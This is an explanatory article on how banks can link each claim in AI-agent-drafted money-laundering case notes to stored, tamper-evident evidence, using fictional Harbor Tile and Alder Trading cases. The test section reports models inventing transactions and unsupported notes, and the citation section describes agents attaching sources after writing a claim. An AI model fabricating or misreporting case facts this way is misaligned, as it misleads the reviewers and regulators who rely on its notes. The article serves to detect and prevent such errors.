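# Linking every claim in AI-written bank investigation notes to its source evidence

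## What an investigation note must prove, and how AI agents get it wrong

Banks must by law monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In the United States, this duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which includes a written narrative, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Most of the work happens before any report exists. A monitoring or screening system raises an alert, which an investigator must examine and then close or escalate. The investigator writes a case note covering what they examined, what they found and why they made that decision. Banks also produce similar notes for "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it carries.

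Banks now give part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as database queries and web searches, over several steps to complete a task. Here it collects the records and drafts the note, and in most banks a member of staff then decides what to do. That person did not do the research, so to check the note they have to trace each claim to an evidence item. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. An evidence item is one stored record, document passage or query result with its own permanent identifier.

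### From alert to report

Suppose that Harbor Tile, an invented flooring wholesaler, makes eleven cash deposits in March, each between $8,200 and $9,800, for a total of $99,400. The company then wires $96,000 to a trading firm abroad. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and it is illegal to split a larger sum to stay under that threshold, which is called structuring. The bank's monitoring system has a rule for repeated deposits just below the threshold, and it raises an alert.

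FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes the next steps (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the bank regulators coordinate). An investigator researches the activity using the bank's own account systems and customer files, and outside tools such as media searches. For Harbor Tile, the investigator pulls the March transactions and some earlier months for comparison, opens the KYC file, looks up the foreign firm in a company registry and searches the news for the owner's name. The investigator then documents the conclusions in a case note, with a recommendation on whether to file a SAR. The note goes to a person or committee with the authority to make the final decision on filing.

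If the decision maker sees nothing suspicious, the bank closes the alert, and the written record can be very short. The FFIEC manual tells banks to document the specific reason for filing or not filing, and FFIEC's examination procedures have examiners look for a process for documenting decisions not to file. The manual now refers examiners to newer guidance on this point. NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, describes documenting a decision not to file as encouraged but not required, in FAQs issued jointly with FinCEN and other agencies, and expects a short statement to suffice in most cases. A two-sentence note has few claims to link, but if either sentence is false, the bank may have closed the alert because of it.

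If the activity does look suspicious, the bank has 30 calendar days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to FFIEC, that period starts when the bank has reviewed the activity and determined that it is suspicious within the meaning of the regulation, not when the alert is raised, so the file must also record the date of that determination correctly.

Several people may read the note after that, and they need different things from it. Before acting, the decision maker must be able to check that the amounts are right, that the records concern this customer and that no contrary evidence is missing. Examiners focus on the bank's process but may test it by reviewing individual decisions, and they will want to see that the recommendation followed from what the bank knew. Law enforcement officers mostly see the SAR, which draws on the same findings, and they need accounts,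 dates and amounts to trace the money.

These readers need the note to show what happened on the account, who was involved and why the bank did or did not find it suspicious. They do not need proof of money laundering, because banks have no obligation to confirm the underlying crime, which FFIEC leaves to law enforcement. Examiners generally should not criticise a bank's interpretation of the facts, but that latitude covers only interpretation. FFIEC also says the importance of accurate subject information in a SAR "cannot be overstated".

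### What a narrative must contain, and what stays in the file

In its current filing instructions, FinCEN (2026) asks for a clear, complete and concise description of the activity, including what was unusual about it. Its checklist includes whether transactions were completed or only attempted, who benefited and how, where the activity took place and whether it was isolated. If the customer or a witness offered an explanation, the narrative must describe it and record who heard it and when. In its guidance on SAR quality, FFIEC arranges the same material under who, what, when, where, why and how. It also prefers individual dates and amounts, where possible, to a total alone. The Harbor Tile narrative should therefore list the individual deposits as well as the $99,400 total, name the destination of the wires and explain why this much cash is unusual for a flooring wholesaler.

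FFIEC defines "supporting documentation" as all the documents or records that helped the bank determine that the activity required a SAR. The bank describes these in the narrative instead of sending them, except that it can attach a single spreadsheet file of up to one megabyte for tabular data, such as a list of transactions. It keeps the documents for five years from filing and produces them when FinCEN, a law enforcement agency or a bank regulator asks, with no court order needed. Older FinCEN guidance on common filing errors explains that investigators cannot readily view supporting documents, so a bank must not use them as a substitute for the narrative.

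A detective reading the Harbor Tile report sees the narrative and perhaps a spreadsheet. Any links from sentences to records stay inside the bank, and somebody may need them four years later, after the investigator has left. FinCEN's checklist doesn't require a citation for each sentence, but a bank can produce the records behind a narrative much more easily on request if it stored those links when it wrote the note.

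### What the agents now do

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a Nebraska bank with $34.6 billion in assets, is one of the better documented users of AI agents. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the software supplier Nasdaq Verafin, covers two agents. One works on enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks run on higher-risk customers. The other works on sanctions alerts, which are possible matches between a name and a sanctions list. David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, says the agents address a problem with manual work, in which investigators gathering information from many systems start from different places. Verafin reports a 50% reduction in time spent on these two tasks.

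Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported the bank's own statement that agents halve research time and extended it to fraud and money-laundering alerts, a wider range of work than the case study covers. In the same month, Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced an agent for money-laundering alerts, expected in the third quarter and limited at first to cash structuring, the same kind of alert as Harbor Tile. It is therefore hard to tell how much of FNBO's money-laundering work the agents were doing by the summer. Nasdaq Verafin also said that more than 650 institutions were using its agents.

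F&M Bank, a $3.3 billion bank in Archbold, Ohio, gives software a smaller role. Its supplier, Abrigo, describes a tool that uses AI to draft a narrative for every alert from customer and transaction data already on the platform, giving investigators a starting point. FIS (2026), a banking technology company, announced in May that it was building a financial crimes agent with the AI developer Anthropic, and that BMO and Amalgamated Bank were taking part in development. FIS promises better SAR narratives and faster investigations, but its announcement gives the current length of an investigation as "hours" in one sentence and "days" in another. FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) reports that by October FIS was offering an Anthropic-built investigations agent to all US banks, including non-clients. Drafting the note is a standard part of such products.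 Oracle's product documentation page *Red Flag Investigation* describes an agent that investigates pre-defined risk factors, collects transaction evidence and turns it into a case narrative.

Nearly all the published results are about speed, and most come from vendors. The notes could have become better or worse even if research time halved.

Banks are also changing how much they rely on human review. Taylor (2026), in *From Automation to Intelligence*, written for Nasdaq Verafin, observes that most institutions begin by leaving the final decision to staff, and that many later grow comfortable with automatic decisions on lower-risk cases. In June, the company announced agents that close false positives by themselves, with each bank choosing how much human review to keep. If a bank lets agents close cases without review, the first person to read a closing note may be an auditor or examiner,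 long after the case was closed.

### The kinds of error

An agent's note can go wrong in at least six ways, which call for different checks.

| Kind of error | Example from a Harbor Tile note |
| --- | --- |
| Invented fact | "The owner explained the deposits to the branch by phone on 2 April." Nobody had such a call. |
| Misquoted figure | The note gives the 12 March deposit as $8,900. The transaction record has $9,800. |
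| Wrong calculation | The note lists all eleven deposits correctly and gives their total as $109,400. |
| Misattribution | The note cites a real fraud conviction, but of another man with the owner's name. |
| Conclusion beyond the evidence | "The owner split the cash to avoid reporting." The file contains only dates and amounts. |
| Omission | The note leaves out two earlier alerts on the same account for the same pattern. |

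Requiring a citation for every claim works best against the invented phone call. No record of the call exists, so the agent must either leave the sentence uncited or cite something irrelevant. A link also makes the misquoted deposit easy to catch, provided somebody opens it. The wrong total is harder to catch because no single record contains the right one, so a reviewer would have to find all eleven records and add up the amounts again.

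A link to the conviction can do harm, because the reviewer who clicks it finds a genuine court record with the right name and becomes more confident. The omission leaves no sentence in the note that could carry a citation, so a reviewer finds it only by looking at the rest of the file.

The sentence about the owner's motive needs particular care because the SAR decision can depend on it. In April 2026 FinCEN added to its instructions that transactions at or near the $10,000 line are not enough by themselves to require a SAR. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade reporting. Links to the eleven deposits establish the pattern, but not that the owner intended to evade reporting. A note that states this intent as a finding makes a judgement that belongs to the decision maker.

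### A test on SAR drafts

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe some of these errors in drafts of SAR narratives. Before building their own system, they gave raw case data to general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and asked for a narrative. The models wrote coherent drafts in the expected format when cases were clean and highly structured, but the drafts became unreliable when cases had several subjects, overlapping types of crime and long transaction histories. The models made up interactions and transactions and added notes that nothing in the case supported, even when explicitly told not to add information. Drafting was fast, but investigators then had to validate and correct the text by hand, which used up all the time saved.

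The test is useful mainly as a description of what goes wrong, not as an estimate of how a 2026 agent performs. Both named models are several generations old, and Naik and colleagues do not give the number of cases or an error rate. Their figure of 20–30% for hallucination comes from other work on language models in general. The point about review effort will probably hold up better. If reviewers cannot tell which sentences are invented, they have to check all of them, and the time this takes depends on how quickly they can get from a sentence to its record.

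Naik and colleagues' own system divides the work among specialised agents, including one that compares amounts, date ranges, jurisdictions and customer identities in the draft with the original parsed data. Six experienced investigators at a fintech company rated its output, giving it an average of 3.52 out of 5 for narrative completeness and 3.06 for efficiency gains. Naik and colleagues convert these scores to 70% and 61%. In their conclusion, they describe the second figure as a time saving of around 61%, but it is a rating of perceived efficiency, and they don't report timing the investigators. The ratings also don't measure how many false statements remained in the drafts after the automatic check, which is what a bank would most want to know.

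### Three meanings of a good citation

A supplier's promise that its agent "cites its sources" could mean any of three things. Citation validity means the cited evidence item exists in the case file. Support means the item shows the claim to be true. Citation faithfulness means the model used the item when it wrote the claim, rather than attaching it afterwards.

Suppose the Harbor Tile note contains this claim: "At account opening the company expected to deposit about $90,000 a month in cash." The citation is valid, since it leads to the account-opening questionnaire, which is in the case file under the identifier given. But the questionnaire contradicts the claim. It gives $90,000 as expected monthly turnover across all forms of payment and lists $10,000 for cash on a separate line. A decision maker who checks only that the link opens, and perhaps that $90,000 appears on the page, could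 close the alert because the deposits look close to what the customer had forecast.

Faithfulness is harder to observe. Suppose the note also says that the foreign trading firm has dealt in ceramics since 2014, and links to a registry extract that gives that date and line of business. The citation is valid and the extract supports the claim, but the model may have written the sentence from a web page it read earlier, or from a guess about whom a tile wholesaler would pay, and then searched the file for a matching record. An agent that works this way may be right in this case, but it looks for records that agree with what it has already written and may overlook those that do not. A reviewer cannot detect this by comparing the sentence with the extract. They would need to know what information the model had in front of it when it wrote the sentence, and even a complete log shows only that the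 extract was available at the time, not that the model used it.

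## Splitting a note into statements and deciding what evidence each needs

Validity, support and faithfulness each concern one claim and the evidence item cited for it, so a bank first has to settle where each claim in a note begins and ends. The example from here on is a note about Alder Trading Ltd, a fictional British wholesaler of office furniture. An agent investigated an alert on the company's account and wrote six sentences:

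- (a) From 3 to 28 March 2026 the account received 14 cash deposits totalling £118,400.
- (b) £99,000, or 83.6% of it, was wired to Meridian Supply FZE within two days.
- (c) The director, Daniel Okafor, was disqualified as a director in 2021.
- (d) At onboarding the customer expected £20,000 of cash a month.
- (e) No adverse media was found on Meridian.
- (f) The activity does not fit the stated business.

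### Eleven claims of six types

These sentences contain at least eleven claims. The table sorts them by type, because the type determines what the agent has to cite.

| Type | Claims in the Alder note | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record fact | Daniel Okafor is a director of Alder. A Daniel Okafor was disqualified in 2021. | The register entry for each, with the date of the lookup |
| Document passage | At onboarding the customer expected £20,000 of cash a month. | The line in the onboarding form, with the heading that shows what the figure covers |
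| Computed claim | There were 14 cash deposits from 3 to 28 March. They total £118,400. Meridian received £99,000. That is 83.6% of the total. It left within two days. | The full set of transactions and the calculation |
| Identity link | The disqualified Daniel Okafor is Alder's director. | Details that match in both records, such as a date of birth |
| Null-result claim | A search found no adverse media on Meridian. | A log of the search: names, sources, date and results |
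| Judgement | The activity does not fit the stated business. | The claims it rests on, and the reason that connects them |

The same words can fall under different types, depending on the underlying records. If the £99,000 left in a single wire, the amount is a record fact and one payment record proves it. If it left in several wires, no record contains the total, so the agent has to show how the payments add up to it.

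Sentence (c) needs evidence that two records refer to the same person, although it looks like the easiest sentence to cite. The company register lists a Daniel Okafor as Alder's director, and the register of disqualified directors has a 2021 entry for a Daniel Okafor. Both records are genuine and both links open on the right name, but neither shows that the two men are the same person. A splitter that follows the wording will probably return two claims, one for each record, and both will pass. The bank therefore needs a rule that adds an identity claim to the list for every outside record about a named person or company, and each identity claim needs its own test.

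*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes the same failure in biographies. One paragraph mixed facts about two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. The paragraph scored 100% because Wikipedia supported each fact on its own.

Sentence (f) poses a different problem because no record could contain it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) takes from argumentation theory the principle that evidence must license a claim, not merely accompany it. Links to the 14 deposits only accompany sentence (f). To license it, the agent has to cite the description of the business in the onboarding form, which none of the six sentences mentions, and give a reason, such as that furniture wholesalers mostly receive payment by bank transfer and that the March cash came to nearly six times the forecast. With the reason written out, a reviewer can accept the facts but reject the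 reasoning.

*SCAFDS* (2026), a design for drafting suspicious activity reports, also sets different requirements for different types of claim. A statement about a suspicious transaction needs a high attribution score for that transaction, and a statement about a counterparty needs one for a specific link between banks. These scores measure how much an input contributed to the detection model's output, so they can show why the model raised an alert but not that the statement is true. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a money-laundering detection system tested on simulated payments, Abolfadl objects that nobody can check an attribution score against an account. Abolfadl prefers to tell investigators which payments, if removed, would bring the alert score below the threshold.

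### How software splits a note

*FActScore* (2023) made it common to check text in units smaller than a sentence. A language model broke a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. The score was the share of these facts that a source such as Wikipedia supported.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a more careful method called Claimify, developed at Microsoft. It has four steps:

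1. Ordinary code cuts the text into sentences and attaches some neighbouring sentences to each as context.
2. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that are not.
3. The model looks for words with more than one possible meaning and resolves them if the context would lead most readers to the same answer.
4. The model breaks the clarified sentence into claims that can stand alone, with square brackets around anything it inferred from context.

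On the Alder note, the third step should correctly identify "it" in sentence (b) as the £118,400. "Within two days" is harder because it could mean two days after each deposit or two days after the last one. If Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence, including the clear parts, so the £99,000 would be lost along with the time limit. The second step would probably remove sentence (f) as opinion. Dropping ambiguous sentences and opinions makes sense for fact-checking a chatbot's answers, but in a case note it would leave a large payment and the main conclusion unchecked. A bank should therefore send ambiguous sentences back to the agent for rewording and keep judgements as a separate type of statement.

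Splitting investigation notes requires two further rules, both already used in prompts from other fields. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) has the model append a date to every claim it extracts from a clinical note. For sentence (d) that would be the date of the onboarding form, and for (e) the date of the search. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims exactly as written, even if they look wrong. Without that rule, a splitter that found "38.6%" in sentence (b) might silently correct it to 83.6%, and the checker would approve a figure that is not in the note. The same prompt also caps the list at four claims per sentence or ten in all, whichever is lower, which would leave out one of the Alder note's eleven claims.

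### Which claims matter most

*FActScore* gives every fact the same weight, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) states, so the date of Alder's first deposit counts as much as the director's disqualification.

*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) weights claims in veterinary answers by the harm they could do. A wrong drug dose, for example, matters more than the wrong year for a study. A model scores each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm that would follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, whether or not it is wrong. The method then raises that score to the power of 2.426, so a claim scored 5 counts about fifty times as much as a claim scored 1. For Alder, this method would rank the identity link and the cash total near the top and the exact date of the first deposit near the bottom.

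The scores depend partly on the scorer's judgment. Veterinary experts agreed less about harm (0.46) than about whether the evidence supported a claim (0.62), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A detailed scoring guide helped the models match the experts. Without it, the correlation between Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores and the experts' fell from 0.73 to 0.66. A bank would need to write such a guide for its own notes.

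I would expect most of the damage to come from using materiality as a filter.

 

*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could find the forward-looking claims that human annotators had marked in 50 stock-market filings. GPT-6 Luna found 73% of them, including 80% of those about market opportunity but 45% of those about organisation and culture. For every model, fewer than 18% of the passages it picked out matched a marked claim. Picking claims out of a long filing is much harder than splitting a six-sentence case note, which is short enough that nobody needs to filter it. It is safer to keep every claim and use materiality only to set the order of review.

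### How often splitting goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o to extract the claims. Of the extracted claims, 99% followed from the source text, and about 80% included enough context that adding more would not change the result of a fact-check or the evidence behind it. The claims covered about 88% of the verifiable details. For a bank, the missing 12% or so is the most worrying result, because omitted details get neither a citation nor a check.

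Later splitters make similar kinds of error:

- Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compared three splitters on long answers from GPT-4. Between 91% and 99% of the claims followed from the text, and between 91% and 98% could stand alone. Two language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately on finer error categories.
- Kartáč and colleagues checked 120 split passages by hand and found problems in 11 (9%). Five had a slight change of meaning, three were not fully split, two had an unresolved reference and one contained uninformative claims. They found no omissions.
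- *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports on 50 sets of claims from a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Twelve were split too finely and eight too coarsely, and three contained a claim that was not in the original answer.

How well a prompt splits text into claims depends greatly on the kind of text. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied the *FActScore* prompt, which was designed for biographies, to three medical answers, and only 14 of the 75 claims were valid. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method that extracts only verifiable claims, gave 9 valid claims out of 10 but left out much of the content. A prompt written for medical answers gave 28 valid claims out of 39. Three answers are a tiny sample, but the gap is large enough to make an untested, general-purpose splitter a poor choice for case notes.

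None of these tests used bank notes. The closest comparison is probably *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which split hospital summaries for 100 patients and had clinicians check the pieces against each patient's records. In summaries written by people, 19.8% of sentences were not checkable statements, often because they were fragments or instructions. After a model rewrote the same text as atomic claims, the figure was 0.4%. A bank could run the same comparison on a sample of its own notes, with investigators splitting them by hand.

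### Too coarse and too fine

If a note is split too coarsely, a checker can miss an error that is grouped with true statements. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a model that checks a three-part claim in one pass may accept it because strong evidence for two parts outweighs a contradiction in the third. Sentence (c) carries this risk because it combines two well-documented facts with one unproven link. *CREDENCE* avoids the problem by checking each part separately and rejecting the whole claim if any part is refuted. The check exists to catch unsupported parts, so coarse splits matter more than *MedRAGChecker* suggests. It treats them as fairly harmless because a checker can still verify a merged claim if all its parts are supported.

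Splitting a sentence too finely removes context that its claims need. Sentence (d) could become "the customer expected cash" and "the expected amount was £20,000". An onboarding form that gave £20,000 as expected cash per year would support both, even though the original sentence would be wrong by a factor of twelve. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California can be split until one of the pieces is "California exists".

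Liu and colleagues propose a middle option, which separates a core fact from qualifiers for details such as time and scope. For sentence (d), the core is that the customer expected £20,000 of cash, and the qualifiers are "a month" and "at onboarding". If the form gives that amount per year, the checker can mark only the period as wrong, which also shows the reviewer where to look.

Splitting doesn't always improve the verdict. When Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence supplied, checking each claim whole gave the best results. With the larger of two models, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) was 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 with *TriQua*. With the smaller model, it was 87.6 without splitting and 83.5 with *TriQua*. Part of the reason is that rejecting one part causes the whole claim to be rejected. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found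 that breaking numerical claims into sub-questions also made verification worse, because some sub-questions drew the model away from the central point. These results are a reason for Alder to keep "14 cash deposits from 3 to 28 March" as one claim with its dates attached.

### Citing per paragraph, per sentence or per claim

If the agent puts all its citations at the end of the Alder note, the reviewer gets at least 19 evidence items: 14 deposits, one or more wires, two register entries, the onboarding form and a search log. Nothing connects them to the sentences they support, so a missing item is hard to notice.

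Citing per sentence is much better for sentences (d) and (e), which have one claim each. It still fails on (c), where two working citations make the sentence look fully documented. Citing per claim lets both a program and a reviewer detect that the identity link has no citation.

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) gives some idea of how models place citations by default. Only 14.8% of the sentences it examined had several citations, and in 79.8% of those the citations were grouped at the end. Human annotators judged that every citation in such a group applied to every fact in the sentence, so the grouping did little harm there. It would do more harm in sentence (c), where each register entry supports a different fact.

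Current models can cite sources claim by claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that most models could attach word-for-word quotes to over 90% of their clinical claims with prompting alone, though a quote may not prove the claim it is attached to. People also seem to judge smaller units more consistently. In the hospital study by Chung and colleagues, clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims and 84.7% of sentences from AI-written summaries. For summaries written by people, they agreed on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences.

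The benefit of splitting a note for automatic checking depends on giving each claim its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on social media rumours in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. Splitting a rumour and matching evidence to each part raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.63. Repeating the same block of evidence for every part gave no reliable gain, and on another dataset it lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. The improvement to 0.63 also relied on human verdicts for each part. Without those verdicts, splitting with matched evidence scored 0.55, slightly below the unsplit rumour. A bank that splits its notes but attaches the whole case file to every claim should therefore expect little improvement in automatic checking.

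Citing evidence for each claim takes reviewers more time. The clinicians in the hospital study spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 judgements, or nearly two and a half minutes each. Direct links should cut that time, but eleven claims still take longer to check than six sentences. A reasonable compromise is to store the links per claim but display the note as ordinary sentences, marking any sentence that contains an unsupported claim.

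The size of the cited passage is a separate choice, and smaller is not always better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided long documents into segments of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite them by number. Citation quality was usually best with segments of four to eight sentences. Moving from single-sentence or other very fine segments to the best size improved citation quality by a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers barely changed. The result applies to prose, such as news articles and onboarding documents, and has little bearing on transaction records, which already come as separate rows.

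Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly people could check the citations. A reader needs enough text to see what a passage is about, and *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that sentence-level citations can omit the subject. For sentence (d), a link to a line reading "Cash: £20,000" is too narrow if the heading above it contains the words "expected monthly receipts". The agent should cite the whole section of the form and highlight the line.

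## Storing evidence so that a link still leads to what the agent saw

The bank has to save each record as an evidence item when the agent retrieves it, and point the citation at the saved item, because the original may later be deleted. For example, the agent might claim that a Daniel Okafor was disqualified in 2021 and cite the web address of the register entry. Section 18 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 requires the government to delete that entry once the disqualification ends. An auditor who opened the link after that would find nothing and might conclude that the agent had made the disqualification up.

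### What an evidence item contains

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a design for sorting money-laundering alerts that includes a good starting list of what to store with each evidence item. Each item has a stable identifier, a source type, an effective date, an access label and a standard text that the model can cite. It can also have structured fields, such as amounts and counterparties. The list has no retrieval time, which a bank needs because the same source can return different results on different days. It also has no hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the content, which a bank needs to detect later edits to the stored text.

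Here is a complete item for the disqualification. The values are invented, but the content uses the fields that Companies House, the UK company registry, publishes for a disqualified person.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | ALDER-0412-E07 |
| Source type | Public register, queried directly at Companies House |
| Source location | Disqualified officers register, officer ID 7KQ2M |
| Retrieved | 9 April 2026, 10:42:07 UTC, by register lookup 118 |
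| Valid from | 14 June 2021 |
| Access | Alder case team, compliance, internal audit |
| Exact content | Forename: Daniel. Surname: Okafor. Date of birth: 3 May 1979. Case identifier: DQ-21-3308. Type: undertaking. Disqualified from: 14 June 2021. Disqualified until: 13 June 2027. Company: Brightway Interiors Ltd. Permissions to act: none listed. |
| Register's version tag | 5b1e…77 (shortened) |
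| Hash | SHA-256, 9c41…e07b (shortened) |

The item records both when the disqualification began, in June 2021, and when the agent found it still listed on the register, on 9 April 2026. The bank only knows that it was still listed on that second date. If a court varied the disqualification undertaking in May, the note would still accurately describe what the agent found in April.

The agent cites this item only for the year, but the bank should store the whole response. A reviewer will need the date of birth to check whether this is Alder's director, and the permissions field to see whether a court has allowed him to run a particular company. Companies House marks the date of birth as optional, so the item should also record which fields were empty at the source. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the register lacked the date or the agent's software dropped it.

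Torres and colleagues protect restricted items by filtering them out before the model sees anything, but a reviewer also needs permission to open whatever the agent cited. Without that permission, the link should show that access is restricted, so that the record doesn't appear to be missing.

### What to freeze for each source

Ledger rows can change after the agent has read them. Suppose a branch corrects one of Alder's 14 deposits from £8,600 to £6,800 on 15 April. Anyone who then repeats the query gets a total of £116,600 instead of £118,400, and cannot tell whether the agent added wrongly or the data changed. The bank should store the rows exactly as the query returned them, along with the query text and the version of the table. OpenLineage's *Object Model*, part of an open standard for recording data flows, has places for the query text and the table version, including the snapshot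 number that some databases assign to each state of a table. The bank still needs the stored rows, because databases often delete old snapshots to save space.

Registers change too, and a bank can follow some of the changes. Companies House offers a feed that marks entries in the disqualification register as changed or deleted and can list the altered fields. After a deletion, though, the feed may contain no data about the person, so the bank can use it to find out why a live link stopped working but not to recover what the agent saw. The Insolvency Service's *Director disqualification outcomes* page, which includes details of the misconduct, keeps each result for only three months.

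The item must also name the source the agent searched. OpenSanctions, which combines many official lists into one database, warns that its copy of the UK disqualification register is incomplete. Finding no entry there is therefore weaker evidence that someone isn't disqualified than finding no entry at Companies House. If the source field contains only "UK disqualification register", a reader can't tell which of the two the agent searched.

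For a scanned document, the bank should keep the page image, the text that recognition software extracted from it, and the name and version of that software. Suppose the software reads the £20,000 on Alder's onboarding form as £26,000, and the agent repeats the wrong figure. A reviewer needs the image to notice the error and the extracted text to see that the software caused it, not the model. If the model read the image directly, the bank should note this in the item and keep the image at the resolution the model received.

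Web pages are the least stable source. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of webpages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. Pages that stay up often change. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes earlier research that found more than 75% of web references in scholarly work led to content that had changed since it was cited.

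A page can also fail without an error message. Web servers send the status code 200 to mean success, but the page itself may be a block notice or an empty shell. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) re-fetched links that AI systems had cited. By status code, 11.8% were dead, but the figure rose to 16.0% when it included error pages and other substitutes sent with a success code. Of 274 cases in which the content seemed to have changed, 217 were failed fetches of this kind. For a bank, the worse risk is at the first retrieval. If a news site blocks the agent and the agent stores the block notice as the article, the sentence "no adverse media was found on Meridian" may be based on an article nobody read. Before saving an item, the software should therefore check that the text looks like an article and contains the passage the agent wants to cite.

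*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that stores some of this evidence. It keeps the address, title and retrieval time with each page's text, and logs pages that it cannot read before excluding them from the risk score. It can also save and reuse search results. Chernakov and colleagues added that option to make their experiments repeatable, but a bank needs the same saved results to show what a search returned on a given day.

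### A live link, a stored copy or both

A live link shows the reviewer the current source, including any corrections made since the note was written, but the content can change or disappear. A stored copy preserves what the agent saw, including any errors, so it is the only fair basis for judging the note. But it can mislead someone making a decision today if, for example, a court has since overturned a disqualification recorded in the copy.

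Most items should have two clearly labelled links. The citation opens the stored copy, and the second link opens the current version. A program can compare the two versions and warn the reviewer if they differ. For web pages, it should compare the readable text, because adverts and hidden code can change each time a page loads. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses SHA-256 hashes of the readable text to detect changes in cited pages. The bank can also keep a hash of the original file to show that its stored copy is intact.

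A hash gives little protection if it is stored with the content in a database that staff can edit, since anyone who changes the text can calculate a new hash. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs that signs the record, timestamps it and enters it in a log that accepts additions but no changes. These measures can reveal later tampering, but they can't show that the recorder captured the source correctly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

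NovaFabric's default setting would be wrong for case notes. If the recorder hits an error, it logs the error and lets the agent continue. That makes sense for a developer who doesn't want monitoring to break a product, but at a bank it could leave gaps in the evidence for a finished note. The software should stop the agent from citing any item that wasn't saved.

### Pointing to a passage inside a document

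A reviewer who follows a link to a 40-page onboarding file still has to search it for the evidence. The link needs to lead to the line that reads "Cash: £20,000", and there are three common ways to specify that line.

| Method | Example | How it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page | Page 3 | A new scan with a cover sheet moves the line to page 4. Even the right page leaves the reader searching. |
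| Character range | Characters 1,840 to 1,853 | One extra character earlier in the text shifts every later position. |
| Quoted text | "Cash: £20,000", with the words before and after it | New recognition software reads a zero as the letter O, or the same words appear twice. |

Character ranges also go wrong when two programs count differently. In the web annotation vocabulary, as *oa:#TextQuoteSelector* documents it, counting starts at 0 and the end position is excluded. A program that starts at 1 will highlight the wrong characters. A program that counts bytes will too, because the pound sign takes two bytes in UTF-8, the most common text encoding.

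Quoted text is usually the most robust of the three, since a program can still search for the quote after the layout changes. Examples from W3C, the body that sets web standards, store the exact words with a short prefix and suffix, which helps when a form contains the same line twice. The text needs consistent spacing and line breaks before anyone records the quote, or the search will fail because of a difference no one can see. W3C also shows how to select a paragraph first and then a quote inside it, which is what a link to the cash line on Alder's form needs.

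All three methods are much safer on a stored copy than on a live page, because the stored text stays the same. If the bank runs better recognition software on old scans, it should save the result as a new item and leave the old text in place for existing links.

A link to a structured record needs to name a field instead of a passage. A person can have several disqualifications, so a link to "the first disqualification's start date" may lead to a different disqualification after the register is updated. Using the case identifier in the link, where the register supplies one, avoids this problem.

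### Recording how each item came about

An item shows what the agent saw, but a reviewer may also need its lineage, meaning how it came to be stored and what the agent did with it. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a general vocabulary for lineage, built on three concepts. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so in PROV the term includes people and organisations as well as AI systems.

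For Alder, the register lookup is an activity, the stored response is an entity it generated, and the AI system is the agent, acting on behalf of the bank. Writing the note is a second activity that uses the response and generates the sentence about the disqualification. If the agent repeats the lookup in May and gets a changed record, the new response should be a separate entity with its own identifier, so the old sentence still points to the April version.

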